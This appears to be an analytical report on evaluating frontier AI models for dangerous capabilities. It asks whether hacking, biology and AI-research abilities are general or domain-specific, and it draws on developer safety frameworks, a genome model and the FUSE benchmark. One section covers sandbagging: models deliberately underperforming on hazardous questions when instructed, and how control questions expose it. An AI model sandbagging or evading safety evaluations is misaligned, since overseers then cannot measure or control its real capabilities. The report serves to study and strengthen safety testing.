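slope ratio = yearly rise after the break ÷ yearly rise before the break

If the index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 25 points a year after it, the ratio would be 2.5. Anthropic tried three break points and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Mythos Preview's score on the index is also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely.

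Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. A straight trend would have ruled this out, but the trend bent, so Anthropic had to explain why. It concluded that the bend came from advances made by human researchers, largely because the people involved said that the models available at the time had not helped much. The public can't check this because the details are confidential, but Anthropic gave external reviewers more information. Anthropic did not treat the bend as a reason to test every hazard domain, although an evaluator who believes that dangerous abilities are general could.

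Another of Anthropic's rules works more like a general trigger. When the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes that report's analysis. Mythos Preview met this condition, so Anthropic reconsidered the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. But Anthropic withheld the model from the public mainly because of the risk of hacking, and it says that its scaling policy did not require that decision. A general trigger can therefore miss a hazard that is not on the list a developer has to check.

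The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also has a threshold based on overall progress. Anthropic would consider it met if AI capabilities as a whole were advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automated research was a plausible cause. Anthropic's reason is that such acceleration could very quickly bring on all the other threats the policy covers, and more. The policy's other thresholds concern particular harms, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

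OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organised around three tracked categories, which the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" rating in any of them requires security controls, but only the first two also require safeguards against misuse by customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026.

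In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework. These prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). They apply in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025), and they give earlier warning within those domains without prompting anyone to look for danger in others.

### Testing one domain in depth

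If a capability is domain-specific, the evaluator can put most of her effort into that domain. She might skip broad benchmarks and pay experts to run a realistic simulation. She would retest after new training in the domain, even if the model's general scores hadn't changed.

Outsiders can further train open-weight models after release. Software-engineering models that were poor at hacking, for example, nearly caught up with general models after practice on simulated hacking attempts, so a low score on release day would soon have been out of date. The developer could also remove material about the domain from the next model's training data. This worked well for facts about bioweapons but would probably work less well for skills like planning.

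A narrow skill is also easier to overlook. Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview might greatly accelerate AI research through "relatively narrow capabilities", without being able to replace most of its researchers. It judged this unlikely, and expected that a specialised ability that strong would be obvious to its staff. That expectation is reasonable for AI research, because the staff use the model for it every day. They don't routinely use it to plan attacks on power grids or grow viruses, so an equally strong skill in those domains could go unnoticed without a dedicated test.

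### A genome model

Evo 2, the genome model described earlier, is narrow by most standards. It can't take a mathematics test or answer a question in English, so evaluators can't compare it with language models on an index like Epoch AI's and wouldn't be alerted to it by the index's scores. They have to select it for testing based on its training data and outputs.

For a genome model, a bottleneck assessment would fit better than a comparison with other genome models on viral sequences, because the comparison wouldn't show whether the model can help design a working virus. Virologists would name the design step that an expert attacker finds hardest, and the evaluator would test the model on a harmless version of that step.

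Evaluators also shouldn't rely on the model's score at release, because anyone with the weights can train the model on the virus data its developers left out. Evaluators should do some of that training themselves, in a secure setting, before measuring the model's capabilities.

She should retest the genome model when someone adds viral data to it. Progress in general AI also matters, though less directly, because a general agent might run the model and explain the results to a novice. The agent and the genome model could each look acceptable alone but be dangerous together. Barnett and Thiergart similarly suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that people would miss.

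Most safeguards for chatbots don't apply to a genome model, which doesn't hold conversations and so can't be trained to refuse requests. The developer can instead exclude data from training, restrict access to the weights, or let approved scientists use the model through a monitored service. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen what customers request. Classifying the model as domain-specific correctly focuses the evaluation on biology rather than persuasion or hacking, but it doesn't reduce the possible harm.

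### What a low score can show

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations give lower bounds on capability, never upper bounds. If a model breaks into a network, evaluators know it can do at least that much. If it fails, better supporting software or further training might have let it succeed, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. A model can also learn from its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part of a task might complete the whole task if given a good manual.

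The outside testers of Mythos Preview called their results on simulated networks and in tests of AI research lower bounds. The model was still improving on the simulated networks when it reached the token limit, and it had too little time to run many experiments in the research tests.

For misuse by people, evaluators only need to find the capabilities that attackers could get out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle if evaluators have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. Evaluators lose those advantages when a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them. Amateurs are also much easier to outperform than a government with its own specialists.

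A low score on a hacking test is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities in other domains, whichever classification is right. If hacking ability is domain-specific, the score has no bearing on biology. If the ability is general, the model may still have failed only because it didn't know some fact about networks, and it could still be capable of planning a virology experiment.

Low scores are more informative on tasks that no dangerous model could fail. Anthropic used a set of research tasks this way, reasoning that a model that failed them lacked skills it would need to accelerate AI research. Such a test provides evidence of safety only while models fail it, and Mythos Preview and the models just before it do so well on these tasks that Anthropic no longer counts the results as such evidence.

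### A hazard score below the general prediction

Suppose a general index predicts that a model will score 60% on a virology test and it scores 25%. The model may simply be weak at virology, since abilities are often uneven. But there are at least four other explanations, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer filtered the training data | Supply the missing reference material | The score recovers on questions that depend on facts |
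| The model or the service around it refuses | Test a version without safeguards, and count blocked replies | The score recovers without new training |
| Poor elicitation | Improve the prompts and tools, and allow more attempts | The score keeps rising |
| Sandbagging | Compare with harmless questions of similar difficulty, then train briefly on the task | Only hazardous answers are poor, and performance recovers unusually fast |

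These checks can overlap. Brief training might undo sandbagging, but it might also teach a filtered model facts it never had. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators can train a model to show its ability only on tasks for which they have examples, so they can't do this for kinds of attack that people haven't discovered.

Refusals can be hard to recognise. *FUSE* describes tests of 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology that distinguish between the model declining to answer and the surrounding service silently dropping the exchange. In the most extreme case, the service dropped 78.6% of exchanges. An evaluator who marked all of those as wrong answers would be measuring the filter rather than what the model could do for someone who got around it.

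A study from November 2026 tested the comparison with harmless questions. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, gave seven open-weight models 50 hazardous and 50 benign questions in each of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each model answered every question three times under each set of instructions. In one condition, the prompt told the model to choose an answer it believed was wrong whenever the correct one could materially help someone do harm. The researchers then calculated

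selective difference = change in hazardous accuracy − change in benign accuracy

If the instruction lowered hazardous accuracy from 85% to 55% and benign accuracy from 86% to 84%, the selective difference would be −30 − (−2), or −28 points. In the experiment, hazardous accuracy fell by 19.6 to 39.3 points and benign accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8. The selective difference ranged from −17.3 to −36.2 points across models. It was largest in chemistry, averaging −43.9 points, compared with −22.4 in cybersecurity and −18.0 in biology.

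So the control questions reveal selective underperformance when it is present. But the models underperformed because the prompt told them to, so the experiment is not evidence that they would do so unprompted. When Qi and colleagues told the models only that they were being evaluated, the selective difference was negative for six of the seven but never larger than 2.9 points.

An evaluator who suspects a model of deliberately underperforming would also not know its score when it isn't holding back, which is the most useful figure. She could only compare its scores on hazardous and benign questions. Without the instruction, the seven models scored 79.1% to 89.1% on hazardous questions and 84.4% to 87.8% on benign ones, so a gap of 30 points would stand out. But filtering hazardous material out of the training data would produce the same gap, and a model that deliberately failed both kinds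 of question would show no gap.

### The cost of each mistake

An evaluator who classifies a general ability as domain-specific leaves other domains untested. If a model scored high on hacking, she might strengthen its cyber safeguards and release it, unaware that the skill at long tasks behind that score had also made the model much better at guiding laboratory work. Nobody would find out until another evaluator or an attacker tried using the model for laboratory work.

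The opposite mistake is to call a narrow ability general. The evaluator then pays for tests that find nothing, and specialists who could have studied the real hazard spend weeks on others. If a developer responds to a high hacking score by making the model refuse more biology questions, vaccine researchers lose a useful tool and the hacking risk stays the same. Monitoring also takes computing power. Constantin reports an overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra, which is a lot in a domain where the model isn't dangerous.

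A simple calculation helps to compare the two. Testing another domain is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the ability extends to that domain, *L* is the expected loss if it does and nobody tests, *q* is the share of that loss that testing would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the tests. With an invented loss of $100 million, a *q* of 20% and a cost of $500,000, testing pays whenever *p* is above 2.5%. For catastrophic harms, then, the evaluator doesn't need to believe that an ability is general. She only needs to be unable to rule it out.

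The same reasoning doesn't justify applying every safeguard everywhere, because safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users every day, while a test is a limited expense. So she can lean towards "general" when deciding what to test and still wait for results in each domain before recommending restrictions. The testing budget is also limited, and 20 shallow evaluations may be worth less than five good ones.

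### A general agent with a high cyber residual

Suppose a new agent has a general index of 160 and a hacking level of 172, a domain residual of +12. The residual is a reason to test hacking in depth. The general index is the better guide to the agent's other capabilities, and the hacking level does not measure how dangerous the agent is overall.

How much the evaluator should test for other hazards depends on the last model she tested thoroughly. If that model had an index of 150, the new one has improved by 10 points, half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and she should rerun all the hazard tests. If it had an index of 159, almost all of the change is in hacking. She could then run a few quick checks in biology and spend the rest of her time testing the model on networks with human defenders, industrial equipment and other targets that might show the limits of its hacking skill.

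She should be careful about assuming that the extra 12 points extend even to nearby skills. Writing drone flight software and hacking both involve programming, yet Opus 5 led Anthropic's drone tests despite writing far fewer working exploits than Mythos 5. Someone who used exploit scores to choose between the two models for drone testing would have chosen the one that did worse on the drone tests.

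OpenAI's Astra may be a real case of this kind, although the company hasn't published a residual. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports large advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by September 1, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra had. OpenAI was sensible to announce the possibility before it was proved, since early tests can show only the least that a model can do. That coding and hacking improved together is also a reason to check other hazards that depend on software.

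Safeguards against the extra hacking ability can be specific to hacking. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitors for prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk uses such as exploit development, and more ordinary work such as looking for software flaws. It plans to block prohibited uses, and usually high-risk ones, in models with strong hacking skills that it releases to everyone. These measures would not catch a request about a biological virus or a drone, so any danger that comes from the model's general level of capability needs separate safeguards.

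### A general model fine-tuned for security

Developers also adapt general models for security work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November 2026, is presumably an example. The extra training is in one domain, so an evaluator might assume that only hacking ability needs retesting.

An evaluator testing a model fine-tuned for security should start with hacking and use harder tests than the original model took, because those may now be too easy. The fine-tuned model also keeps most of the original's abilities, so if the original was good at biology, the security version probably is too, despite its name. The evaluator can use the original's biology results as a starting point and repeat a sample of the tests, since training in one domain can raise or lower scores in another. Long exercises in planning an experiment would be the best ones to repeat, because persistence learned from hacking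 might help there.

Evaluators need to recheck refusals in full because specializing a model can make it refuse less. Training on mathematics made one model noticeably less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the developer of a security model may deliberately make it more compliant so that it will help defenders. Suppose the original model refuses 95% of dangerous biology requests and answers 30% of the rest correctly, while the security version refuses 88% and answers 31% of the rest correctly. The share of requests that get a correct answer rises from 1.5% (0.05 × 0.30) to 3.7% (0.12 × 0.31), so the risk more than doubles even though biological capability hardly changes.

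For a model built to help security teams, vetting customers makes more sense than refusing to discuss exploits, since customers need that help. The developer can keep strict refusals in biology, where security teams need little help. Removing hacking data from training would defeat the model's purpose, but the developer could start from a base model that was never trained on the most dangerous biology.

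### Testing hazards without classifying the capability

An evaluator could avoid much of this by testing each hazard directly, without asking whether the capability is general. The hacking case supports this approach. Researchers still can't say how much of the Mythos models' exploit writing came from security training, but they can watch the models write exploits. If a developer has to decide this week whether to release a model, evidence that it can write exploits is more useful than evidence about where that ability came from.

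Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a procedure in which the evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty, plots the success rate at each level, finds the level at which success falls to a chosen rate, such as 10%, and then compares the results with a threat model. Several combinations of skills may be enough for the same attack, and the model is a concern if it has any one of them. For an autonomous attack on a large company, skill at writing deceptive emails matters little alone but a great deal if the model can also exploit flaws and move from one machine to the next. The procedure does not depend on where the skills came from.

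*FUSE* takes a similar approach to individual hazards, measuring a model's knowledge, how well it resists pressure to reveal that knowledge, and how useful its answers are when that resistance fails. Some of the 12 models had similar knowledge but very different resistance, which labels like "general" and "domain-specific" would not capture. Evaluators can add a new hazard by writing new test materials and keeping the rest of the procedure. The automated judge gave scores 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so evaluators can use the results to rank models but not to determine how dangerous any of them is.

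Direct testing covers only the hazards that someone has thought of, and Barnett and Thiergart expect threat models to miss some. It is also too expensive to repeat in full for every version of every model, so developers need a rule for when old results still apply. Any such rule assumes something about how broadly abilities generalize. Even a direct test is a proxy for the real task, so it relies on the skill carrying over.

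Tests organised by hazard can also miss the abilities that connect hazards. *FUSE* leaves out long autonomous tasks, although the ability to carry out a plan over many hours is one of the most likely links between hacking and laboratory work. An evaluator who stopped classifying capabilities would still need to measure that ability separately.
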